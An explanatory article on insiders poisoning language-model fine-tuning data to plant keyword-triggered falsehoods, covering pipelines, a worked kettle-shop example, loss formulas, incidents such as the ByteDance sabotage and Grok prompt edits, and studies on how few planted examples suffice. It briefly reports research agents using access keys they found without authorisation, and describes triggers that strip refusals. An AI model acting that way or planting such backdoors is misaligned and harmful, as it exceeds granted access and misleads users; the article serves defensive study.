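# Insider poisoning of fine-tuning data: keyword-triggered misinformation in language models and the controls against it

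## What does it mean to poison fine-tuning data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns of language from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how it answers or to fit it to a task, such as serving a shop's customers.

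Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Some poisoning leaves a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, an ordinary keyword or a whole topic. An insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the data, might use a backdoor to make a model state a falsehood whenever a chosen name comes up and answer everything else as before. How an insider could do this depends on how the data is made and who handles it.

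### The pipeline and the people in it

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete pipeline from Amazon in more detail than developers usually give, so it is a good case to follow.

The first step is to collect or write examples, which in their simplest form pair a request with a good answer. The Amazon team took all of its 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and used the records as distributed. Several of those datasets already included answers generated by other organisations' models, so many people outside Amazon could have altered a record.

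Other developers pay outside companies for the writing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which contract coders, lawyers and journalists to evaluate, correct or generate training data. Mercor alone hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor can normally see and change only their own tasks, while the vendor can usually read and edit a whole batch before delivery.

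Some training data comes from people whose jobs have nothing to do with AI. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, records personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, all of whom can add training data through routine work. In the paper's threat model, none of them can access the model's code or the training machines. The paper's attack scenarios are hypothetical, but its list of jobs seems a fair account of where hospital data comes from.

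Automated agents, language models that run commands and browse the web on their own, have recently joined the list. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents a base model, a target test and ten hours on one graphics processor to find data, write training code and run it. In one run, an agent assembled 203,178 examples for a coding test, ran into a time limit and cut the set to 20,000, all without human involvement. Some agents used access keys they happened to find to generate more data without authorisation. The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) repeatedly search a public hub, download datasets and add the entries they select to a training pool. Those in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) get command-line access to inspect the data and apply their own selection rules. All three are research set-ups. In a company, an agent like this would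 most likely run under an engineer's account with that engineer's access rights.

Labelling comes next and produces two types of data: supervised examples, which give the model an answer to imitate, and preference ratings, which record which of several answers a person thought better. Developers commonly use the ratings to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *MedXIAOHE* (2026), which describes a medical model, medically trained annotators fact-check candidate answers and rank them. Contractors may also grade an answer against a detailed rubric, as Fortune (2026) reported of Mercor's contractors. The person credited with a rating did not always produce it. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using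 AI to do the critiquing.

What a dishonest annotator can do depends on the type of data. Someone who writes supervised answers can put a false sentence straight into the data, while someone who only rates answers has to wait for a false one to turn up and then mark it as better. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on the ratings in which a few poisoned examples tie a trigger phrase to a falsified reward, and later training carries the effect into the language model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that reuses the preferred answers from preference pairs as supervised examples, so a false answer that a dishonest annotator marked as better can become one the model is trained to imitate.

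Engineers then clean the data, which requires permission to read, rewrite and delete any of it. Amazon's scripts repaired malformed tags and incomplete final turns and dropped records without answers. The team also removed 4,187 examples for actual or suspected overlap with the tests it planned to use, since scores overstate a model's ability if it has already seen the questions. People manually reviewed unusually high match counts and kept 11,874 candidates they judged harmless. None of the cleaning steps that Chang and colleagues describe checks whether an answer is true.

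Mixing is the step that sets how much of each source goes into the fine-tuning data. Examples of general tool use made up 39.6% of Amazon's set by count but only 14.2% of the text scored in training, because they are short. An engineer who sets the shares can change what the model learns without writing any new text, by repeating one source or leaving another out.

A few engineers then run the training. They can read the full dataset and change the training code. In Amazon's run, the model was trained on every example three times and then went through seven stages of reinforcement learning, ending with RLHF.

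Testers then question the finished model and score its answers, and many of them never need to open the training data. At release, somebody uploads the model file or connects it to a service. That person doesn't need to change the data either, but can replace the file.

Insiders are a concern mainly because they can reach the data without breaking in, but definitions differ over whom to include. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) limits the term "malicious insider" to a member of the developing organisation who has privileged access to data, code or weights and has to get past reviews, audits and pre-release tests. A broader definition also includes contractors and suppliers, which suits an industry that buys so much of its data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) likewise raises the concern that an adversary could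 become an outside contractor.

### A wrong founding year

In an invented example, a kitchenware shop fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 examples of good customer service. Someone on the catalogue team secretly adds 50 more in which the customer mentions Quillmere Kettles, a manufacturer that opened in 1962. The answers in these 50 examples are helpful and correct, except that they give 1987 as the year the company began. Suppose the attack works perfectly.

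| What the customer asks about | Assistant without the planted examples | Assistant with them |
|---|---|---|
| When Quillmere Kettles began | 1962 | 1987 |
| How to descale a Quillmere kettle | Correct instructions | Correct instructions, plus a remark that Quillmere has made kettles since 1987 |
| How to descale another maker's kettle | Correct instructions | Correct instructions |
| When a parcel will arrive | Correct answer | Correct answer |

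The model gives a wrong date when a customer mentions Quillmere, in the same tone as its other answers. Customers who never mention Quillmere get ordinary service, so they have no reason to complain.

Three measures describe an attack like this, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for all of them. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are planted, here 50 out of 10,050, or about 0.5%. (Counting words instead of examples would give a different figure, as Amazon's mixture shows.) The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the shop asks 200 questions that name Quillmere and 188 answers give 1987, the rate is 94%. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger, such as 920 right answers out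 of 1,000. This score is hard to interpret without the score of the same model trained without the planted examples, and a careful attacker wants the two to match.

When a model answers in free text, evaluators also have to decide what counts as successful poisoning. An answer that puts Quillmere's start "some time in the eighties" is wrong in the same direction as the planted year but doesn't state it. Fendley and colleagues allow for such answers by scoring each one from 0 to 1 instead of yes or no.

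A high attack success rate does not guarantee high clean accuracy. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) trained four models to stop refusing harmful requests whenever a made-up word appeared. GPT-2, an old, small model, had the highest attack success rate at 95.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 78.9%. TinyLlama had a lower success rate, 85.7%, but kept 98.7% clean accuracy, so its backdoor was probably better hidden than GPT-2's. The experiment shows how the two measures behave, but half the training set was poisoned (400 planted examples and 400 clean ones), so it provides very little evidence about what an insider who controls half a percent of the data could do.

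The experiment also differs from the kettle shop in who activates the backdoor. Makhlouf and colleagues divide a backdoor attack into injection, when the planted data changes the model, and activation, when the attacker feeds in the trigger. At the shop, customers do the activating by asking about Quillmere. The literature has no settled name for this variant. Fendley and colleagues call it an identity trigger, because the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a backdoor attack by a pattern in the input that sets off the attacker's chosen behaviour, but it classifies bad answers to queries that contain a particular word as "targeted poisoning". For an auditor, the label matters less than the fact that the attacker doesn't need to do anything once training ends.

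### How one training run teaches the rule and the exception

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a penalty called the loss. For a request $x$ and a desired answer $y$ made of word-pieces $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the usual loss is

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\sum_k \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each piece of the answer, having read the request and the pieces before it. If the model gives the desired piece a probability of 0.9, the penalty for that piece is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6.

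Now call the clean set $D_c$ and the planted set $D_p$. The training code sees only the two joined together, and it looks for the parameters that make the total loss smallest. In the form that Makhlouf and colleagues give, with slightly simpler symbols:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell(x,y;\theta) \; + \sum_{(x,y^*)\in D_p} \ell(x,y^*;\theta) \Big]$$

Every request in the second sum contains the trigger, and $y^*$ is the answer the attacker wants. The formula separates the sums for clarity. Nothing in the data marks an example as planted, and the code applies the same loss to every example.

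At the start of the shop's training run, the model gives "1987" a very low probability after the word Quillmere, so the planted examples have a high penalty at that point in the answer. Each correction is larger the more wrong the model is, so 50 surprising examples have more influence than their number suggests. The easiest way to reduce their penalty is to link the trigger directly to the planted answer. Relearning the history of every kettle maker would add a far larger penalty, because the first sum penalises any change that spoils the ordinary answers. The model therefore learns the ordinary task and one exception to it.

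This account is simplest when the trigger never occurs in the clean data, as with a made-up word, but a company's name may occur there. If 300 of the shop's own examples mention Quillmere and give 1962, lowering one sum tends to raise the other, and the result depends on the numbers of clean and planted examples and on how distinctive the planted requests are. If the clean examples never mention the firm, both sums can fall together because nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicts the falsehood.

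### Other routes to the same wrong answer

A customer who reads "1987" has no way to tell how it got there, and poisoned training data is only one possibility.

The shop's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the customer's messages, may contain a false statement. If someone writes the wrong year into it, the assistant will probably repeat that year, but the model itself has not changed, and deleting the line removes the error. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that attackers can even build a triggered behaviour through the system prompt, with no access to training data.

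In a prompt injection, an attacker puts false text in material the model reads while it works. For example, a rival might hide a sentence on a product page that the assistant looks up. NIST attributes the weakness to how applications combine untrusted text with trusted instructions in a single input. The effect normally lasts only as long as the assistant keeps reading that page.

Swapping a model file is also different from poisoning data, because someone alters the finished weights and passes them off as the original, and the training data may be clean. Users can detect the swap by checking the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, though Zingg and colleagues note that not all of them will. The check does not detect poisoned data. The shop trained the Quillmere model itself and meant to release that exact file, so the hash matches.

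An honest mistake is the hardest case to distinguish from poisoning. NIST's catalogue of attacks reasonably excludes flaws that no adversary caused, but an investigator at the shop has to consider them. If a clerk misreads a smudged brochure and copies 1987 into 50 records, those records could be identical to the saboteur's and could produce the same assistant. Testing the model therefore can't show whether the change was deliberate. To find out, the shop needs to know who changed the records, when, and what else that person changed.

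## Are insiders the most likely source of poisoned fine-tuning data?

If the kettle shop found its 50 wrong records, the manager would probably suspect the catalogue team first. The manager might think that staff could plant wrong records most easily, that they are more likely than other people to try, or that they could do the most damage. These are separate claims, but people discussing "the insider threat" often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

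Good evidence supports the claim that insiders can poison fine-tuning data more easily than outsiders when the data is private. There is very little evidence that insiders are more likely to try, and two 2026 papers that rank attackers reach different conclusions on this. The damage depends less on who did the poisoning than on how many organisations use the poisoned data or model.

A little arithmetic shows why ease doesn't settle who the likeliest source is. For any group $g$, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

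$$E_g = n_g \times a_g \times s_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of people or organisations in the group, $a_g$ is the chance that each one tries in that year, and $s_g$ is the chance that an attempt works. Suppose 200 people can change a developer's data, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying, and half of all attempts succeed. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year. Now suppose 20 outside groups take an interest and each has a 1 in 10 chance of trying, but only 1 attempt in 200 works. That also gives 0.01. An insider's attempt is a hundred times likelier to succeed in this invented example, yet insiders and outsiders are equally likely sources. Nobody has good figures for $a_g$, for any group.

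### Why the job is easier from inside

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, makes the clearest case that insiders can poison data more easily than outsiders. Someone who wants to poison pre-training data can put text on the public web, but can't control whether a developer collects it, whether it survives filtering or whether it changes the model in the intended way. Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. An insider may also be able to study the filters and write examples that will pass them.

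Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data, because companies expect strangers to tamper with the web and may underestimate their own staff. They give no measurements, and they may be wrong, because a fine-tuning set can be small enough for people to read a fair part of it, while nobody can read a pre-training corpus. But reading only helps if the reviewer knows the right answer, and one who has never heard of Quillmere Kettles would probably pass all 50 records.

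Some developers rely on public datasets for fine-tuning, as the Amazon team did. A stranger who contributed to one of those datasets could have some of the influence that only an employee or supplier would have over private data.

The insider's other advantage is that planting data can look like ordinary work. A radiology technician files images every day, and a few more would not stand out in an access log. Abtahi and colleagues point out that building a model in-house doesn't solve the problem. Hospital staff can plant examples in an internal system just as effectively as in a commercial one, and a hospital usually has a smaller security team than a large vendor.

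Large developers may also give their staff a wide view of the pipeline. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anybody at OpenAI who could access its code could see the technical details behind many company projects. The article relies on five people familiar with the company's practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as outside attackers. Read access would help an insider learn which datasets matter and what checks they go through, though it would not by itself let them change the data.

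The claim that insiders can poison data more easily is partly true by definition. If "insider" includes contractors and data suppliers, then almost everyone with legitimate access to private data is an insider, and outsiders have to break in or use deception. Zingg and colleagues define the term more narrowly, so they would count a dishonest worker at a labelling company as an outsider. Anyone who claims that most poisoning will come from insiders therefore needs to say which definition they mean.

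### Two rankings of attackers

Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the primary threat and call it "the most feasible and widely documented attack model for data poisoning". They drew on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on healthcare systems. An insider carries out five of them. In a sixth, someone poisons a commercial medical model before hospitals buy it, and the possible culprits are an employee of the vendor, a state or a competitor.

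Insiders are prominent here because of how the study was set up. Abtahi and colleagues gave priority to papers that, among other things, examined "realistic" threats such as insider access, and they defined the insider's powers as part of their method. The attacks are "widely documented" only in laboratory experiments, in which researchers plant the data themselves and measure what the model learns. Such experiments can show that a few hundred planted examples, a number one employee could add, are sometimes enough, but they can't show which people would do it.

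The paper acknowledges most of this. It assigns medium confidence to five of the scenarios, low confidence to three and high confidence to none. Its detection delays are also expert estimates, not measurements of how long hospitals took to notice real attacks. They are usually 6 to 12 months, but 3 to 5 years for the organ transplant scenario.

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers. They rate insiders as moderately likely to attack, and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed. They also list AI agents that pursue their own goals, but don't rank them. States have strategic reasons to tamper with AI, large budgets and a record of sabotage, such as the Triton malware that targeted industrial control systems. Insiders have access and detailed knowledge, but severe legal consequences discourage them.

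This ranking is also a judgement. Triton shows that capable attackers sabotage industrial equipment, but it doesn't show that states poison training data. Banerjee and Aarne at least weigh an attacker's reasons for and against trying, which a claim about likelihood requires. Abtahi and colleagues list possible goals but say little about what would hold an attacker back.

The two papers disagree less than their rankings suggest, partly because they concern different victims. Banerjee and Aarne write about the most advanced AI systems and US national security, while Abtahi and colleagues write about hospitals. A foreign intelligence service has obvious reasons to tamper with a model that government analysts use, but almost no reason to make a model give a wrong date for a kettle company.

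The categories also overlap because states can recruit a company's staff, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. If an intelligence service pays an annotator to plant examples, the attack could correctly be counted as a state attack, because the state instigated it, or as an insider attack, because the annotator used their access to edit the data.

### Executives and junior staff

Banerjee and Aarne think executives deserve particular scrutiny among insiders. A senior leader can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that might expose them. Junior researchers and engineers, by contrast, work directly on the data and the training runs, and their actions attract less notice than an executive's.

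One could go further and argue that the main worry should be executives and states. As AI systems take over more of the research at leading companies, fewer junior people will handle the training, while executives are likely to keep their access. An executive, or a state with covert access to the company, could also use a model without the usual refusals to do the technical work. The main concern would then be people who can direct the automated researchers and switch off the monitoring.

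That argument is fairly convincing for the attack it addresses, a model that secretly works for somebody across many situations. Such an attack would take sustained effort and protection from curious colleagues. The argument is much less convincing for a single falsehood tied to a keyword. An executive who wanted the shop's assistant to give the wrong year could have someone put it in the system prompt or make it company policy, in which case the attacker is what Zingg and colleagues call a malicious developer. A contractor with a grudge may be able to tamper only with the data.

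### Motives and deterrents

Banerjee and Aarne give three motives for insiders: ideology, recruitment by a foreign service and personal grievance. Abtahi and colleagues add two more, harming a rival health system and manipulating clinical or financial outcomes for personal gain.

Money is a debatable motive. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals out of their main list because poisoning is technically demanding and pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. They consider a trader who buys certain shares, poisons a model to praise them and profits when other people follow its advice. They doubt the scheme would pay, because the trader couldn't predict how far the model would move the market, and regulators watch for unusual trades.

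This dismissal goes too far for keyword misinformation. Abtahi and colleagues mention drug companies that might want to steer prescribing towards their own products. Such a company would only need a clinical assistant to slightly overpraise one drug, and wouldn't have to time a market. An employee who already edits the records doesn't need much technical skill to add a false sentence to them. Bribing one annotator could be cheap, though no source gives a price.

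The main deterrent is that employees can be traced through their personal details and system accounts. Banerjee and Aarne expect an insider who is caught to face criminal prosecution and civil claims, but they see some uncertainty in US law. The Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who use legitimate access to subvert a model.

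Prosecutors can win cases against AI insiders who steal. BakerHostetler's *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (2026) recounts how a San Francisco jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. He had used his ordinary credentials and approved tools to move more than 1,000 files about Google's AI computing systems. The threat of prosecution evidently did not stop him. It may deter a poisoner even less, because a wrong date in 50 records could be a typing error and is therefore easier to explain away than a thousand files in a private account.

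### Ways in from outside

An outsider can poison fine-tuning data without hiring or bribing anybody. They can contribute to a public dataset or, if the developer trains on users' ratings, repeatedly give high ratings to the answers they want. They can also publish a poisoned model and wait for other people to build on it.

The last of these is cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI model* describes how the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear spent about an hour and less than $100 fine-tuning a freely downloadable model until it reliably wrote code with a serious security hole. She controlled the whole training process, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger could get into a company's private data. But a stranger wouldn't need that access if the company downloaded the finished model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues,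 2026) describes the same danger for coding agents, which poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to run an attacker's commands.

An outsider who publishes a poisoned model usually can't choose who downloads it or what further training it will get, so the method suits a keyword that comes up everywhere, such as the name of a famous politician or a common drug. An insider, such as a clerk at the kettle shop, knows what the shop's customers ask and can pick a name that matters only to that shop.

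Abtahi and colleagues describe a stranger route for outsiders. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories. Automated note-takers record the histories accurately, and the notes later become training data. None of the patients touches a computer system. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario and say it has no precedent. If it is at all realistic, it mostly shows how much easier poisoning would be for an employee, because one records clerk might do alone what would otherwise require hundreds of people to keep a secret for at least a year.

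Attacks through stolen accounts are harder to classify as insider or outsider. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, which plants a backdoor in a finished model by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without any training. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and Microsoft notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. The company has not seen attackers use the technique. Lazarus isn't data poisoning, but a compromised account could be used for that too. An outsider with an annotator's password can do whatever the annotator can, and the log will show the annotator's name. If an investigator at the shop traces the 1987 records to a clerk's account, that is a good lead, but someone else may have used the account.

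A vendor combines the two kinds of risk because its staff have an insider's access to the data and it may supply many customers. This is why Abtahi and colleagues, who treat insiders as the primary threat, rate supply-chain attacks as having the highest impact. In their scenario, a poisoned commercial model affects 50 to 200 institutions at once. They cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in software that the supplier then distributed to thousands of organisations. With the same number of planted examples, a supplier's employee, or an outsider who broke into the supplier, could reach far more patients than a hospital employee, who would normally reach only those whose care depends on that hospital's model.

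### What has actually happened

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an insider poisoning training data to plant a keyword backdoor in a deployed model, though several recorded events resemble part of such a case.

| Event | Insider? | Poisoned training data? | Trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance training sabotage, 2024 | Yes, an intern, according to the company | None reported; the allegations concern code and model files | None reported |
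| Changes to Grok's instructions at xAI, February and May 2025 | Probably; xAI's promised remedy was aimed at employees | No, the system prompt | None reported |
| Jailbreak text and DeepSeek R1, early 2025 | No | Probably, through public text | Yes, a request naming the text's author |
| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, an engineer, prosecutors allege | No | No |

The ByteDance case comes closest to insider sabotage of a training pipeline. The company confirmed that an intern had interfered with its model training and that it had dismissed him (Rogelberg, 2024). According to the company's account in Marketing-Interactive, the intern was angry about how his team allocated resources, and he wrote and modified code to attack a research project's training tasks in June and July 2024. ByteDance later sued him in a Beijing court, which Insurance Journal (2024) noted was an unusual step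 against an intern.

According to People Matters, ByteDance alleged that the intern put random delays into training, ended sessions, reversed training steps and altered colleagues' model weights, then sat in on the troubleshooting meetings and used what he heard to refine his methods. The allegations also include a "backdoor" in saved model files, which here means that the files gave him unauthorised access to systems. Nothing suggests that a model learned to respond to a keyword. This is only the company's account, and it complained that the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing. ByteDance also said that the interference had not affected its large models, and that rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated.

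The case is still useful evidence about motive. If the company is right, a quarrel over resources was enough to make a junior person sabotage his own team for weeks. The case is less reassuring about detection. ByteDance investigated because training kept going wrong, but a careful data poisoner would let training run normally.

Somebody at xAI made a deployed chatbot spread misinformation by changing its system prompt, a more direct route than poisoning its fine-tuning data. According to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo, the "unauthorized modification" was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes and promised new checks on its employees, Bloomberg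 Law reported in *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

Neither incident involved training, and xAI could undo the May change by restoring the prompt. Someone who can edit the system prompt has a faster way to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood, so data poisoning appeals mainly to people who lack that access or want a falsehood that can't be found by reading the prompt. The May change was also easy to notice because Grok raised the subject with people who had asked about something else. Far fewer people would have seen a falsehood that appeared only when a user mentioned one uncommon name.

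In the DeepSeek case, the model probably learned a trigger from its training data, but no insider was involved. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its restrictions when a request mentioned Pliny and told it to behave as he had made other models behave. This worked without a live internet connection, so they conclude that R1 had learned from the GitHub collection.

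That is plausible, but Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator had no version of R1 trained without the collection to compare it with, and they cite no confirmation from DeepSeek. They also don't establish whether the text entered in pre-training or in fine-tuning. R1 could have learned about Pliny from other people's posts. The request also asked openly for rule-breaking, so it may have worked partly as an ordinary jailbreak. Banerjee and Aarne later cite the episode as a successful backdoor and as proof that such attacks already happen, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Even if it was a backdoor, its effect was to remove refusals, and no false claim was tied to the trigger.

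The most prominent insider case of 2026 involved alleged eavesdropping. OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, and prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with illegally intercepting conversations, according to the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The Indian Express reports that a Saudi royal kept in touch with him and tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer denies any foreign subterfuge, and the charge is unproven. Even if it is proven, the case would show that an engineer at a leading developer took a serious risk to gather information, but it would not be evidence that insiders are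 willing to poison data.

### How much the missing cases tell us

It is tempting to read the lack of a confirmed case as evidence that insiders don't do this. How strong that evidence is depends on how often a real case would become public. If each successful attack has a chance $d$ of coming to light, independently of the others, then the chance of hearing about none of $k$ attacks is

$$P(\text{none public}) = (1-d)^k$$

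If each attack had a 50% chance of coming to light, the chance that 20 attacks would all stay hidden would be about one in a million. If each had only a 5% chance, all 20 would stay hidden about 36% of the time. The true chance of an attack coming to light, $d$, is unknown but probably low. The attacker designs the falsehood to appear rarely and look normal, and a company that finds one may prefer to fix it quietly. It is also hard to prove who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that a backdoor in a model's data is hard to attribute to the model's developer, because someone else could have poisoned the data before the developer collected it. An employee could make the same excuse. The public record therefore gives some reason to doubt that such attacks are both common and easily noticed, but it doesn't rule out a modest number of hidden ones.

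General statistics about disloyal employees can't replace the missing data on insider poisoning. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* reports a survey in which 29% of 1,200 workers in the UK, the US and Europe said they had sabotaged their company's AI plans. "Sabotage" there includes opting out of AI training courses, ignoring company guidelines and refusing to use the tools. The closest example to poisoning is that some workers, in extreme cases, tampered with performance figures to make AI look bad. The 29% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people with access to a training set would poison it. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, also sells generative AI to businesses.

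Calculating a usable base rate for insider poisoning would require knowing how many people could change fine-tuning data, over what period, and how many of them tried, including those who failed. A developer can count the people with access from its own access lists, but no source gives a figure for how many tried.

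## How many planted examples does it take?

Most insiders can reach only part of the data, such as their own labelling tasks or a few product records. Whether that is enough depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training examples or a fixed number of them. In fine-tuning experiments, the number has mattered much more than the share, and attacks have usually needed between a few dozen and about a thousand planted examples.

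The gap between the two assumptions widens as datasets grow:

| Size of the fine-tuning set | 100 planted examples as a share | Planted examples needed if an attack takes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 9.01 million (Amazon's set) | about 0.001% | 90,100 |

An annotator who writes 20 examples a day could plant 100 in a working week, but would need about two years to plant 10,000. If attacks needed 1% of the data, one dishonest annotator would pose little threat to a developer with a million examples. If they need only about 100 examples, a large dataset gives almost no protection, and its size makes a planted example less likely to appear in a reviewer's random sample.

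### The older assumption

Earlier work on pre-training assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, for example 0.1%, whatever the size of the model. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text to plant, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. Papers on fine-tuning often gave the amount of poisoned data as a percentage too.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested an attack by someone who could contribute training examples but could not see the model's weights. They fine-tuned models on ten classification datasets, planting examples meant to make any text naming James Bond seem positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, a three-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned him, across thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did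 not fall.

Planting only correctly labelled examples, which a human reviewer would be more likely to approve, was less effective. With 100 of them the error rate was 55.6%, and with 400 it was 77.6%.

The ten datasets held roughly 5,000 examples, so 100 planted examples were about 2% of the data. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their results can't show whether the effect depended on the number of planted examples or their share of the data. The number of training passes also mattered, because the model saw each example ten times. After only two passes through the same data, the error rate was 21.4%.

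### Separating the number from the share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

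The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. Success was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable damage, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

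Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to an insider's situation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a nonsense phrase followed. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and combined ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and planted examples that paired the trigger with a harmful answer. For a given number of planted examples, making the dataset a hundred times larger barely changed the attack success rate.

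Souly and colleagues examined one of these models more closely, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them planted. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a harmful request contained a similar but wrong phrase, the model refused 93% of the time.

Fine-tuning itself lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions, partly because the training answers were free text and the test was multiple choice. The original Llama model scored 95%, the poisoned model scored 75%, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with nothing planted scored only 50%. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original could therefore lead a reviewer to mistake the effect of fine-tuning for a sign of poisoning.

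Souly and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That model needed more planted examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, and they couldn't establish why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its method. In a second task, the trigger made the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

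They fitted a formula to the German results, where $m$ is the number of planted examples and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

Solving for the number of planted examples that gives a success rate $s$ yields

$$m = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/s)\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

Dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on $m$, the number of planted examples needed. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises $m$ by only about 17%, which is why the title says "near-constant". The formula is less useful for predicting $m$ itself. It gives 32 to 37 planted examples where the real runs needed 50 to 90, probably because the constant 0.9 is rounded. That rounding does not affect the 17%. Souly and colleagues also warn that many other formulas would fit the same points.

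### Training settings and later clean data

The learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the model's parameters, affected the number of planted examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 planted examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 planted examples at the lowest. An annotator doesn't choose the learning rate and may not know its value.

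A developer could lower the learning rate as a defence. When Wan and colleagues cut theirs to a tenth, the error rate on James Bond texts fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, but ordinary accuracy dropped by 8%.

The order of the training examples also matters. In the Llama experiments, planted examples worked best when they were spread evenly through the training run. Engineers commonly shuffle their data, which would spread the planted examples without any effort from the insider. When the planted examples all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many planted examples the model had seen.

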